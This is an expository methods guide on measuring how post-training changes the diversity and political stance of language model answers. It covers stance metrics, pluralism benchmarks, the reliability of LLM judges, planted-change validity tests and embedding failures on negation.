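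### When the order of the codes matters

Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence treat all codes as equally different. On an ordered scale, Wasserstein distance also measures how far the answers moved. With equally spaced codes, it is

W = Σ |F_base(j) − F_aligned(j)|,

where F(j) is the share of answers at or below point j, and the sum covers every point except the last. The result is the average number of steps. The examples below use a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con".

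| Base answers | Aligned answers | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (bits) | Wasserstein (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All only pro | All mostly pro | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All only pro | All only con | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Half only pro, half only con | All neutral | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half only pro, half only con | All only pro | 0.5 | 0.31 | 2 |

Wasserstein distance is better for measuring how far opinion shifted along a genuine scale. In the first two rows, it distinguishes adding a small caveat from completely reversing position, which the other two metrics treat alike. It is also less sensitive to one-step errors by the judge. If the judge places one answer in five one step off, Wasserstein distance changes by at most 0.2 steps out of 4, but total variation can change by 0.2 out of 1.

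Jensen–Shannon divergence is better than Wasserstein distance when the codes have no natural order or when the middle of the scale is a different kind of answer. In the last two rows, Wasserstein distance is the same for a model that has become neutral and for one that has picked a side. Refusals and off-topic answers have no place on the scale, so anyone using Wasserstein distance should report the shares of these answers separately.

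### Stance in realistic writing tasks

In the best-known large study of stance in open-ended text, Röttger and colleagues extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests from real conversations between users and chatbots. A typical request is "write a blog about" followed by the issue. They combined 1,000 of the requests with each issue and sampled five answers to each resulting prompt from each of eight tuned models at temperature 1. Each model's stance distribution on an issue therefore comes from about 5,000 answers, enough to make sampling error negligible.

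A model counted as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its answers had the same code. Every model had a clear tendency on more than 70 percent of the issues, and GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212. It was neutral on 69 of these, including the ethics of abortion, and leaned for or against on 111. For example, it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language, which is contested in the United States.

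They then computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each pair of models on each issue and averaged over issues. The highest average was 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, which they describe as an extremely high degree of similarity. This low value makes the models look more alike than they are, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference when the difference is small. For example, two models that answer yes 58 percent and 42 percent of the time have a divergence of 0.02 bits. The average also hides larger gaps on single issues. On China's political system, Qwen 2.5 72B most often wrote positively, while the other models leaned negative.

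One study compared models with American voters by subtracting the share of texts against an issue from the share in favour. On the death penalty, self-identified Democrats scored −0.04 because they were almost evenly divided. A model that always wrote balanced texts would score about the same, so this measure can't show whether a model reproduces a division of opinion or avoids taking sides.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted the method to Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy propositions with 77 writing requests and three framings, and collected 148,302 answers from six systems. ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often than the others, and Grok differed most on topics such as migration, crime and gender. All six were closest to the Social Democrats, but no system's distances to the parties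 differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

Neither study included base models, so neither measures what post-training changed. Both also pool stances across many writing requests, so a model that always praised an issue in poems and always criticised it in essays would look varied. An investigator could run the same requests on the base and tuned checkpoints of OLMo 2 and compute the distance between their stance distributions for each request before pooling the results.

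### Multiple choice against free text

The option a model picks in a multiple-choice question is a poor guide to what it writes freely. Many studies of political views still rely on such questions because they are easy to run and need no judge. Röttger and colleagues say that a model's stances in constrained formats often differ from its stances in more realistic open-ended settings, citing earlier work by some of the same researchers. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also reports that the two formats produce different patterns of answers.

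The difference can go in either direction. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) collected 156,000 answers from six models to the Political Compass Test, a political questionnaire. The models' arguments were more alike than their positions, so comparing only the positions would exaggerate the differences between models. Some of Dierking and colleagues' checkpoints could still argue for a side they no longer picked, and for those checkpoints multiple choice alone would exaggerate the loss.

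The two formats are related, however. Dierking and colleagues trained models only on multiple-choice questions, but the models' free-text answers also moved toward the trained side, as rated by a judge on a seven-point scale. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that loaded terms and premises shifted stance in both formats. Multiple choice can therefore suggest which questions to examine, but any claim about what users read needs coded free text. An investigator who wants to use multiple choice on a thousand questions can test both formats on a random hundred of them and report how often each model's most common position matches across the two formats.

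### Benchmarks of Overton pluralism

A yes/no scheme can miss much of a debate. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States, a sample designed to be representative, and gave each person three of 60 contested questions. For each question, the participants:

1. wrote their own view;
2. rated how well the answers of eight tuned models represented it, from 1 to 5;
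3. voted on whether they agreed with other people's views.

The researchers grouped people with similar voting patterns and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4. A model's score on a question is

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found,

and its overall score is the average over questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. On gun control the method found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the majority view (about 61 percent of participants) and a mixed position (about 5 percent) would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

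The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 after adjustment for the questions. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.17, and pooling the best answers from all eight would score 0.69. The ranking depended on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 political questions but worst, by the weighted score, on the 45 questions about wider values. DeepSeek V3 was first overall, but o4-mini had come first in an earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which had 100 people and 30 questions.

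Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with perceived political neutrality. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem less neutral (correlation −0.41), but seven models are too few to establish this relationship. Coverage and perceived neutrality are still different things, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most viewpoints.

Other methods take the viewpoints directly from texts. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks crowd responses into claims and checks how many a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's belief, so prompts in a comparison should not hint at one. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) groups the sentences of book reviews into themes, then groups the reviews by the themes they contain. It reports the share of review groups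 that a model covers and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's and the human group frequencies, since a model may express every perspective but in the wrong proportions.

Coverage of a single answer doesn't show how views vary between samples. In the car-ban example, a single answer from the base model presents both sides 10 percent of the time, but five independent answers together do so 89 percent of the time. For the aligned model, the figures are 85 percent and nearly 100 percent. Reporting coverage for both one answer and several together would show how much of the difference between the models disappears when a user asks more than once.

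### How often judges are wrong

Röttger and colleagues had two people code 500 answers, and a third settled the 14 disagreements. They then tested 13 language models as judges, each with eight prompts. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, had a macro F1 score of 0.77. (F1 combines a judge's false alarms and misses for one code into a number from 0 to 1, and macro F1 averages it over the codes.) The score rose to 0.88 when they merged "only" with "mostly", because the judge rarely confused pro with con. A study that uses this judge can therefore measure which side an answer favors more reliably than how strongly it favors that side.

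Percentage agreement can be misleading when one code is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected if both coders used the codes at the same rates but assigned them at random. Suppose two coders agree on 90 percent of answers from each model in the car-ban example. For the base model's mix of codes, C is 0.30 and kappa is 0.86. For the aligned model's, C is 0.74 and kappa is only 0.62, because two coders who labelled nearly everything "both" would often agree by luck. Investigators should report agreement separately for each model, with the table of which codes the coders confused.

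A judge may also be less accurate on one model's answers than on another's. When Nie and colleagues gave models a single argument and asked them to find the matching opinion in a list, the best model picked an opinion from the correct side 95 percent of the time, about as often as people did. On paragraphs that mixed arguments from both sides, the best model identified the majority side only 76 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for people. All twelve models failed on 34 of the paragraphs, 20 of which contained a concession to one side followed by an argument for the other.

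If the base model mostly gives one-sided answers and the aligned model mostly gives mixed ones, this kind of error occurs mainly in coding the aligned model's answers. Newer judges may do better than these models, and real answers are more coherent than paragraphs assembled from separate arguments. Still, the human check should include plenty of answers that begin by conceding a point.

A judge can also share the aligned model's leanings, especially if both come from the same developer or were trained on similar preference data. The judge may then label a slanted answer as balanced. If four of the aligned model's seventeen "both" answers actually argued for the ban, the correct counts would be 6 yes, 1 no and 13 both, and the total variation distance would fall from 0.75 to 0.55. Röttger and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B both as the judge and as one of the eight tested models. *Pluralistic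 Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends checking judges against people, particularly on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge.

Such errors can occur even when summary statistics look good. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge to predict how well people would feel represented, and report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. But they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so each ranking still contained seven human scores. Ranking the models by their eight predicted scores alone gives a correlation of 0.26. The judge overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10 and ranked it first, whereas people ranked it seventh. The human scores were close together, so small errors could change the order. But the judge's average error was 0.66 rating points, barely better than the 0.70 from predicting each rating as the average of the same person's ratings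 of the other seven answers.

Removing the models' names doesn't fully blind a judge, because headings, bullet points and stock openings show which answers came from the aligned model. An investigator can strip these before coding and then test whether the remaining differences in style affect the codes. One test is to rewrite a sample of one-sided base answers in an assistant's style, have a person confirm that the position is the same, and code them again. If many move from "yes" to "both", the judge is responding to style.

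### Correcting the counts with human codes

A random subset coded by people can correct the judge's counts as well as check them. For each code and each model,

corrected share = judge's share of all answers + (human share − judge's share) in the subset.

Suppose a judge labels 85 percent of an aligned model's 2,000 answers "both". People then code a random sample of 200 of those answers and label 76 percent "both", while the judge labels 84 percent of the same sample that way. The judge overstates the share by 8 points on the sample, and subtracting 8 from 85 gives a corrected share of 77 percent for the full set.

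If the judge and the human coders disagree about "both" on 10 percent of the subset, the standard error is about 2.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the 200 human codes alone. Adding the judge's codes therefore helps, but less than having 2,000 human codes would. The interval should still come from resampling whole questions.

Each model needs its own human-coded subset, because an error rate estimated from a base model's one-sided answers may not apply to an aligned model's balanced ones. The coders should include people from both sides of the question, because the correction takes their codes as the truth and any leaning they share carries over into the corrected results.

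## Testing what each metric detects and misses

Investigators can use human-coded answers to test metrics as well as to correct a judge. Because they know the position of every answer in the pool, they can change one property on purpose and check how each metric responds. This tests a metric's sensitivity, which is how reliably it moves when a given kind of change is present. A metric is valid if its movement reflects the property that the study makes claims about. A metric that reacts to every change of opinion and equally to every change of format is sensitive to opinion but is not a valid measure of it.

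### Planting known changes

1. For each prompt, randomly split the coded answers into two halves, each as large as a batch in the real comparison.
2. Compute the metric between the untouched halves, and repeat with new splits. The 95th percentile of these values is the detection threshold.
3. Change one property in a chosen share of the answers in one half.
4. Recompute the metric over many splits. The share of values above the threshold is the metric's power at that dose.
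5. Repeat with larger doses, then with the next property.

A diversity metric scores one set at a time, so the value to record is the difference between the two halves' scores.

| Planted change | How to make it | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stance flip | Rewrite "no" answers as "yes" answers | Format, length and number of arguments |
| Restyling | Rewrite answers in the aligned model's format | Position and arguments |
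| Lost minority view | Replace the answers of one rare kind with others from the pool | Number of answers |
| Lengthening | Add background that favours neither side | Position and format |
| Refusals | Replace random answers with refusals | The remaining answers |

The test has to flip answers in only one direction, such as from yes to no. If a pool is half yes and half no, flipping every answer produces another even split, so a good metric should show no change.

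A language model will usually do the rewriting, and it leaves traces of its own style. To control for this, the same model can paraphrase answers without changing their format or the position they take, so that any change in the metric comes from the rewriting itself. The public CANNOT dataset already has this structure. According to a post in the Hugging Face forum thread *Sentence similarity models not capturing opposite sentences*, about half of its 77,376 text pairs are negations and the rest are paraphrases.

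Testing at increasing doses matters because some metrics change direction as the dose rises. For a pool split evenly between yes and no answers, the effective number of kinds (the exponential of semantic entropy) is 2.0. It rises to 3.0 when a third of the answers become refusals, then falls to 1.9 when 80 percent do. A single test at 80 percent would suggest that refusals hardly affect the metric.

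### A metric that mainly detects style

Suppose an investigator tests energy distance on 200 contested questions, using batches of ten answers split evenly between yes and no. Changing every "no" to "yes" moves the metric by 0.02, while rewriting every answer in the aligned model's style moves it by 0.11. When the investigator compares unedited halves, the metric's average over the 200 questions has a standard deviation of 0.006, so the detection threshold is about 0.010.

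Energy distance grows with the square of the share of answers changed, so halving that share cuts the distance to a quarter. The power figures below assume normally distributed noise of the same size at every share.

| Share of eligible answers changed | Flip: movement | Flip: power | Restyling: movement | Restyling: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001 | 8% | 0.007 | 31% |
| 50% | 0.005 | 21% | 0.028 | Over 99% |
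| 75% | 0.011 | 59% | 0.062 | Over 99% |
| 100% | 0.020 | 95% | 0.110 | Over 99% |

This metric mainly detects style. An aligned model that changed the style of 43 percent of its answers but kept every position would score 0.02, the same as one that dropped one side of every debate.

Increasing the number of questions to 800 would reduce the noise and raise the power to detect a half-dose flip from 21 to 51 percent. It would not fix the metric's sensitivity to style, because restyling would still move the metric 5.5 times as far as a flip.

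The investigator also cannot subtract the style effect to find the stance effect, because the two shifts can partly cancel or reinforce each other in the embedding space. A real comparison that gives 0.13, for example, cannot be split into 0.11 for style and 0.02 for stance. Even if each shift were the same size in combination as alone, the total could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.22. The investigator therefore needs a separate planted test that combines both changes.

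The metric is much worse at detecting the loss of a minority view. If "no" makes up one answer in ten and then disappears from every question, the metric changes by only 0.0008, because the lost share is a fifth as large as in the previous case and the effect depends on its square. Detecting that change four times out of five would take about 70,000 questions. Stance coding would show roughly 200 "no" answers among the 2,000 in one batch and none in the other.

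These comparisons depend on a fair restyling. The flip is the largest one-way change of stance that the even pool allows, so the planted style change should be about as large as the real difference between the two models. A more extreme restyling, such as a rewrite in rhyming verse, would make any metric seem too sensitive to style.

If a metric fails, an investigator can try embedding a one-sentence statement of each answer's conclusion, or rewriting both models' answers in the same style. Either fix may also remove hedges, so the investigator needs to rerun the full set of planted tests.

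### Whether embeddings separate opposed opinions

The invented figures are based on how embedding models treat negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Human raters had scored the paraphrase 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the original, but eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar, and the ninth scored the two equally. One of the eight, gte-base-en-v1.5, gave a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the original and its negation and 0.82 between the original and the paraphrase.

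Cao then ran the comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether a model placed that sentence closer to its negation or to its original partner. The negation was closer in 99 percent of cases when people had rated the partners as nearly unrelated (0 to 0.2), in 52 percent when the rating was 0.6 to 0.8, and in 23 percent even when people considered the partners close to equivalent (0.8 to 1). The models thus treated a sentence and its negation as roughly equivalent texts that differ in some detail.

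These were single sentences with a mechanically inserted "not", and few were opinions. Real answers for and against compulsory voting also differ in their arguments, so an embedding model has more than a negation to tell them apart by. *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) argues that the problem extends to opinions, because standard sentence embeddings do not separate similarity of topic from similarity of stance. It warns that searching or clustering tweets about abortion with such embeddings would group both sides together.

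Their remedy was to fine-tune an embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, on arguments from Kialo, a debate website where each argument supports or opposes the claim above it. One of their training objectives takes a claim, an argument for it and an argument against it, and minimises

max(d(claim, pro) − d(claim, con) + margin, 0),

where d is the distance between two embeddings. The loss is zero only when the opposing argument is farther from the claim than the supporting one by at least the margin. The data came from 5,631 discussions with 430,034 arguments, and the test discussions were separate from the training discussions. *TATA* (2023) uses a related training method for stance classification, drawing texts with the same stance together and pushing those with different stances apart.

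Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to filter out statements such as "I disagree", whose position is unclear without context. Short answers from a base model can be unclear in the same way, so a flip test should include some.

Cao left the embedding models unchanged and gave more weight to the dimensions that best separate negations from paraphrases. This significantly improved the handling of negation, including in embeddings built on large language models. The vectors evidently already contained information about negation, but it had little influence on cosine similarity.

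It's less clear how far these failures persist in the newest embedding models. Cao's main test used models from 2023 and 2024. Ghafouri and colleagues report the same fault in embedders based on large language models, but those also predate the current generation. A study should therefore run the flip test on the exact embedding model it uses, and on the stance-aware model for comparison. The stance-aware model is public, and its Hugging Face model card, *Stance-Aware Sentence Transformers for Opinion Mining*, recommends it for opinion mining.

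Large generative models still have trouble with negation too. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that, in 37 to 71 percent of cases on their benchmark, recent models repeated their original answer when the question was negated. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Coding a finished answer is a different task, but this result is a good reason to include negated conclusions when checking a judge.

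### Construct, convergent and discriminant validity

A metric has construct validity if it measures the concept in the claim it is used to support. In the claim "The aligned model expresses fewer views," "views" could mean positions or arguments. An investigator has to decide which before testing a metric, because a model can lose half its arguments and keep every position.

Convergent validity means agreement with other measures of the same concept. For example, if an embedding distance measures change of stance, it should be large on the questions where human codes also show a large change. The other measure needs to be independent, because two metrics computed from the same embeddings can agree closely even when both miss negation. Human similarity judgments could serve as the independent measure for opinions. *Measuring Similarity of Opinion-bearing Sentences* (Tay, Zhang and colleagues)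 found that annotators tended to agree on whether two opinion sentences were similar.

Noise limits the agreement that any study can observe:

observed correlation = true correlation · √(reliability of A · reliability of B).

Reliability here is the correlation between two measurements of the same questions, each using a new set of answers. If both measures have a reliability of 0.6, which is plausible with ten answers per question, even a perfect relationship between them would give an observed correlation of only 0.6, so 0.5 would be a good result.

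A metric has discriminant validity if it does not simply track something other than its target. Sentiment is easy to mistake for stance. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) analyses a set of tweets in which 60 percent of those about atheism had positive sentiment, but 63 percent opposed atheism. Across all topics, only about 35 percent of the tweets in favour of their topic were positive. A metric that tracks sentiment could therefore appear to measure stance on one question and fail on another.

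Suppose that, across questions, an embedding distance has a correlation of 0.30 with the change in human-coded stance and 0.65 with the change in answer length. If stance and length are measured about equally reliably, this is poor evidence that the distance measures stance, even if the 0.30 correlation has a very small p-value. The planted tests are better at showing which change affects the distance, because length and stance may change together in real answers.

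### Tevet and Berant's tests of diversity metrics

The best-known framework for testing diversity metrics comes from *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020). A person or a model writes sets of responses under a setting that controls one aspect of their diversity. A metric's score is the rank correlation between its values and that setting.

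The decoding test, DecTest, varies the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.2. For the content test, ConTest, crowdworkers wrote five responses to a prompt, varying the content as much as possible, then picked one of them and rephrased it five times. Both sets have varied wording, but only the first has varied content. In one low-diversity set, every reply to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" is a version of "not much". Because ConTest has just two levels of diversity, a metric without tied scores can reach a correlation of only about 0.87, even if it separates the two levels perfectly.

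McDiv is a larger collection of 6,000 such sets. The researchers also selected a harder half in which distinct-n has zero correlation with content diversity, so variety of wording doesn't help identify the diverse sets. The table gives the range over three tasks: ending a story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word prompt. Accuracy is the share of sets that the best single cut-off correctly classifies as high or low in content diversity. Sentence-BERT is a 2019 sentence-embedding model, and its score here is based on average cosine similarity.

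| Metric | DecTest correlation | ConTest correlation | ConTest accuracy | Accuracy on 200 hard McDiv sets per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76–0.91 | 0.33–0.57 | 67–77% | 46–57% |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65–0.80 | 0.59–0.77 | 79–90% | 79–88% |
| Human raters | 0.69–0.81 | 0.63–0.85 | 81–95% | 85–94% |

The two tests favour different metrics. Someone who validated metrics by raising the temperature would choose distinct-n, which is hardly better than guessing on the hard sets. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes a text's form and affects its meaning less.

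Writing quality can bias human ratings of diversity. In Tevet and Berant's pilot, graduate students in language processing gave low diversity scores to sets of responses that were diverse but badly written. Tevet and Berant don't give a figure for this effect. In the main study, they had raters score the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when judging diversity.

This bias could distort a comparison of base and aligned models. If raters mark down the base model's clumsier answers, they will underestimate its variety and therefore how much variety is lost in the aligned model. Raters in the pilot also struggled with sets of more than ten responses, so a study with 16 answers per prompt should show them smaller batches. The human scores became stable at about 200 sets with ten ratings each, which cost $360 per experiment. Asking people to rate every pair of responses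 cost three times as much, and those ratings tracked temperature less well.

### The 2025 evaluation on commonsense generation

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested twelve metrics on sets of four sentences. Each sentence had to combine given concepts, such as "dog", "walk" and "park", plausibly. Much like the procedure above, the study included increasing numbers of paraphrases in the sets. The first numerical column below shows the effective number of kinds if each paraphrase counts as the same kind as its original. The other columns show the study's average scores, where higher means more diverse.

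| Set of four sentences | Effective kinds | Self-BLEU-3, reversed | Embedding distance | Chamfer distance | Entropy-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate sentences | 4.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 20.1 | 9.52 |
| One sentence and its paraphrase, two others | 2.8 | 73.4 | 22.0 | 12.4 | 9.42 |
| Two sentences, each with a paraphrase | 2.0 | 64.2 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 9.60 |
| One sentence with two paraphrases, one other | 1.8 | 63.3 | 17.5 | 9.5 | 9.66 |

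The paper states that all the metrics fall as paraphrases replace separate sentences, but Entropy-2, which measures how evenly two-word phrases occur, ends higher than it started. Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each sentence to its nearest neighbour, falls and then rises. It is very low when every sentence has a paraphrase and higher when one sentence has none. On a contested question, it could therefore make a nine-to-one split look more varied than an even one.

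The researchers also created low-quality text by shuffling the words in sentences or asking for nonsense. They then measured how often each metric agreed with GPT-4o on which of two sets was more diverse. For sets from GPT-4 Turbo, self-BLEU-3 agreed on 73.5 percent of the high-quality pairs but only 27.6 percent of the low-quality ones, well below the 50 percent expected by chance. The Vendi score on embeddings agreed on about 80 percent of both. This is a reason not to use self-BLEU on a base model that sometimes produces garbled text.

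Human annotators did not check GPT-4o's judgments of low-quality text, which weakens the low-quality result. They agreed with GPT-4o 80.6 percent of the time on 70 pairs, all of high quality. The prompt also told GPT-4o not to treat nonsense as real diversity, so the low-quality figures measure agreement with a model following that instruction.

### The conditional-surprise metric

In June 2026, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, proposed a metric that needs neither embeddings nor categories. A separate base model reads the answers to a prompt one after another. If they are repetitive, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. The score is

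D = C · aₙ,

where aₙ is the surprise of the last answer given all the others, in bits per byte of text, averaged over random orderings. C is 2 to the power of minus the average surprise per byte of each answer on its own, which lowers the score for gibberish.

On Tevet and Berant's data, the new metric was less accurate than Sentence-BERT on all nine combinations of dataset and task. The gaps were 3.0 to 16.9 percentage points. The paper's figures of 3.7 to 21.0 percent are relative to Sentence-BERT's accuracy. Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing its results on the whole benchmark, so even these results may overstate the metric's accuracy.

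The benchmark is also flawed because the writers chose which response to rephrase for the low-diversity set, and in the story task they tended to choose specific or dramatic endings. These endings had higher surprisal under the scoring model from the first response onward, before repetition could have any effect. This puts a metric based on surprisal at a disadvantage on such data for reasons unrelated to diversity.

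Another test used sets of 20 responses to "Write a short piece about rain", each built to contain between one and ten kinds of text. The surprise of the last response rose steadily from 9.3 bits with one kind to 77.8 bits with ten. But the kinds were formats such as haiku, recipe and computer code, so the test shows that the metric is sensitive to format, not whether it is sensitive to opinion.

The metric also fell from 0.48 for the OLMo 2 7B base model to 0.28 for the final model on 150 general prompts, after the researchers cut the answers to each prompt to equal length. Some of this drop may come from a loss of incoherent answers, which base models often mix with coherent ones. In the researchers' artificial examples, such a mixture scored 0.41 with their main scoring model, compared with 0.19 for several distinct kinds of coherent answer. The researchers also used chat templates for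 the tuned models but not the base model, so format may explain part of the difference.

### A content test for contested questions

None of these three evaluations tested its metrics on sets of answers that take different positions on contested questions. Tevet and Berant used stories, casual comments and film dialogue, and only proposed a test of varied sentiment in film reviews. The 2025 evaluation used everyday concepts, and the 2026 one applied its metric to general prompts. A set of answers could score well by varying in content, even if none of the answers disagreed. A metric that passes ConTest could still score arguments for and against compulsory voting as near duplicates.

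Kialo would be a convenient source for a better test. For each of 200 claims, an investigator could build one set of five arguments that all support the claim and another that mixes support and opposition. Both sets would contain five different arguments in different wordings, matched for length and tone, so the sets would differ mainly in their mix of positions. A third set, with one argument paraphrased five times, would show whether the metric responds more to variety of argument or variety of position.

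The argument to paraphrase should be chosen at random, to avoid the flaw in McDiv. The claims must also be absent from the embedding model's training data. Overlap is a particular concern for the stance-aware model, which was trained on Kialo. Because Kialo arguments are short, the test also needs a second version with full-length answers from the models in the study.

### Sensitivity by metric family

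In the table, cells marked D follow from the metric's definition or from arithmetic, cells marked E rest on an experiment, and cells marked U still need a planted test. The E cells for MAUVE and SOL come from Kornhardt and colleagues' perturbation tests, and the E cell for length under lexical diversity comes from Shaib and colleagues. "Change of side" means a shift such as 60/40 to 40/60, which leaves variety unchanged.

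| Metric family | Stance change | Lost minority view | Length | Style | Refusals | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood divergence | Yes, but often a small part of the total (D) | Strongly in KL(b‖a), weakly in KL(a‖b) (D) | Total can grow with each token (D) | Strongly (D) | Yes, mixed with all other changes (D) | 1 to 10 answers to each of about 500 prompts (E) |
| Energy distance or MMD on embeddings | Weak separation of negated sentences (E); full answers (U) | Weakly, because the lost share is squared (D) | U | U | U | 10 to 20 answers to each of a few hundred prompts (D) |
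| MAUVE and SOL | MAUVE weak for changes in early words (E); opinions (U) | SOL registers the loss of a major topic (E); rare views (U) | Cutting the last few tokens changes MAUVE (E) | SOL registers small corruptions (E); ordinary restyling (U) | U | About 5,000 texts per set (E) |
| Lexical diversity | No response to a change of side (D); weak on varied content (E) | U | Strongly (E) | Repeated templates lower it (D) | Identical refusals lower it at high doses (D) | 200 sets of 5 answers, as in ConTest (E) |
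| Embedding diversity | No response to a change of side (D); good on varied content (E) | Weakly for a small share (D) | U | U | Up or down, depending on the dose (D) | 200 sets of 5 answers, as in ConTest (E) |
| Conditional surprise | Opinions (U); fair on varied content (E) | U | Longer answers tend to score lower per byte (D) | Strongly, for variety of format (E) | U | 5 to 10 answers per prompt (E) |
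| Coverage of coded kinds | Only if a kind appears or disappears (D) | Recall falls by the view's share (D) | Only through sorting errors (D) | Only through sorting errors (D) | New refusals lower precision (D) | 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a 5% view (D) |
| Stance coding | Yes (D) | Yes, with enough answers (D) | Only through coding errors (D) | Only through coding errors (D) | Yes, with a separate code (D) | 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a 5% view (D) |

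## Deciding what a measured narrowing means

Even when a metric passes every planted test, a fall in diversity can have several explanations. Post-training may have removed bad answers, merged several views into each answer, made some views rare unless a user asks for them, or left the model unable to express some views at all. Most users would welcome the removal of bad answers and object to the loss of a view, but both lower a diversity score.

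Follow-up tests can help to tell these explanations apart:

| Explanation | Narrowing after dropping off-topic and incoherent text | Arguments per answer | Different arguments across all samples | Request for a rare view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers removed | Mostly disappears | Little change | Little change | Succeeds |
| Views merged | Remains | Rise | Little change | Succeeds |
| Views suppressed by default | Remains | Little change | Fall | Succeeds |
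| Views lost | Remains | Little change | Fall | Fails |

More than one explanation can apply to the same question. Aligned answers are usually longer, so each has room for more arguments, which can offset a loss of views in the total argument count across samples. A fall in that total is therefore stronger evidence that views are missing than a steady total is evidence that they survived.

### The case that views merged

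The main evidence for merging comes from Lake and colleagues, who compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial questions. They gave the base model only the question, with one heading for the query and another for the answer. The chat model's answers were more alike (a similarity of 0.36, against 0.17 for the base model) and much longer (412 words, against 37), and most presented both sides. GPT-4 rated them much higher for helpfulness (4.78 out of 5, against 2.21) and factual accuracy (4.26, against 2.30).

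Lake and colleagues also tested whether the chat model had dropped anything useful, using 50 more general questions, such as requests for time-management advice. For each chat answer, they drew five base answers. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat answer covered each base answer's content and how helpful each base answer was. Base answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. They concluded that quality control and merging largely explain the apparent loss of diversity.

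For contested questions, that conclusion goes further than the evidence. The coverage test didn't include the 434 controversial questions, so nobody checked whether the "yes" and "no" answers that became rare contained arguments that the "both" answers left out. Five samples per question are also too few to show which rarer views disappeared. The label "both" doesn't show how fairly an answer treats each side either, since it could apply to an answer with four paragraphs for one side and a sentence for the other.

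More "both" answers are not always an improvement. One of the 434 questions asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and a balanced answer may be worse than a plain "no".

Lake and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which probably made the chat model look more consistent than it was. If a single token decides between "both" and a one-sided answer, that temperature turns a 90/10 split into about 99/1.

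The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo are hard to reconcile with merging as a general explanation. Its answers to the controversial questions averaged only 98 words, less than a quarter of the length of Llama 2 Chat's, but they were even more alike, with a similarity of 0.45. So a model can be very repetitive without writing long surveys of the debate. The stance analysis didn't include GPT-3.5 Turbo, so we can't tell what its short answers had in common.

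Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have changed their post-training methods a great deal since. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. They found no sign that alignment systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but they warn against taking this as evidence that models handle diverse views well in high-stakes settings.

Their second experiment tested whether the base model could produce answers like the chat model's. They prompted it with three worked examples and a short summary of the chat answer it was meant to imitate. On the controversial questions, the closest of five base answers had an average similarity of 0.31 to the chat answer, not far below the 0.36 between two chat answers. The comparison favours the base model, since it sets a best of five against an average and the summary reveals much of the content. Still, the result supports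 the idea that post-training mostly selects from what the base model can already do. To find out whether post-training has left the aligned model unable to express some views, an investigator would have to check whether it can still produce the base model's answers.

### The case that answers really narrowed

The April 2026 study of Olmo 3 by Karouzos and colleagues is newer and much larger, with 13 checkpoints, 15 tasks and 16 answers per prompt. The table shows how the average embedding distance between answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's. The last column covers the contested prompts of PRISM and comes from the study's scores for each task.

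| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end, all tasks | Kept at the end, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% | 22% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% | 22% |
| RL-Zero (six models) | None | None | −7 | 93% | 90–98% |

The Think line was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this explains its steep early drop in variety. The Instruct line was trained on data from more sources, and its first stage raised variety over the Think checkpoint it started from. But the two lines also had different starting points, so the comparison can't prove that the data made the difference.

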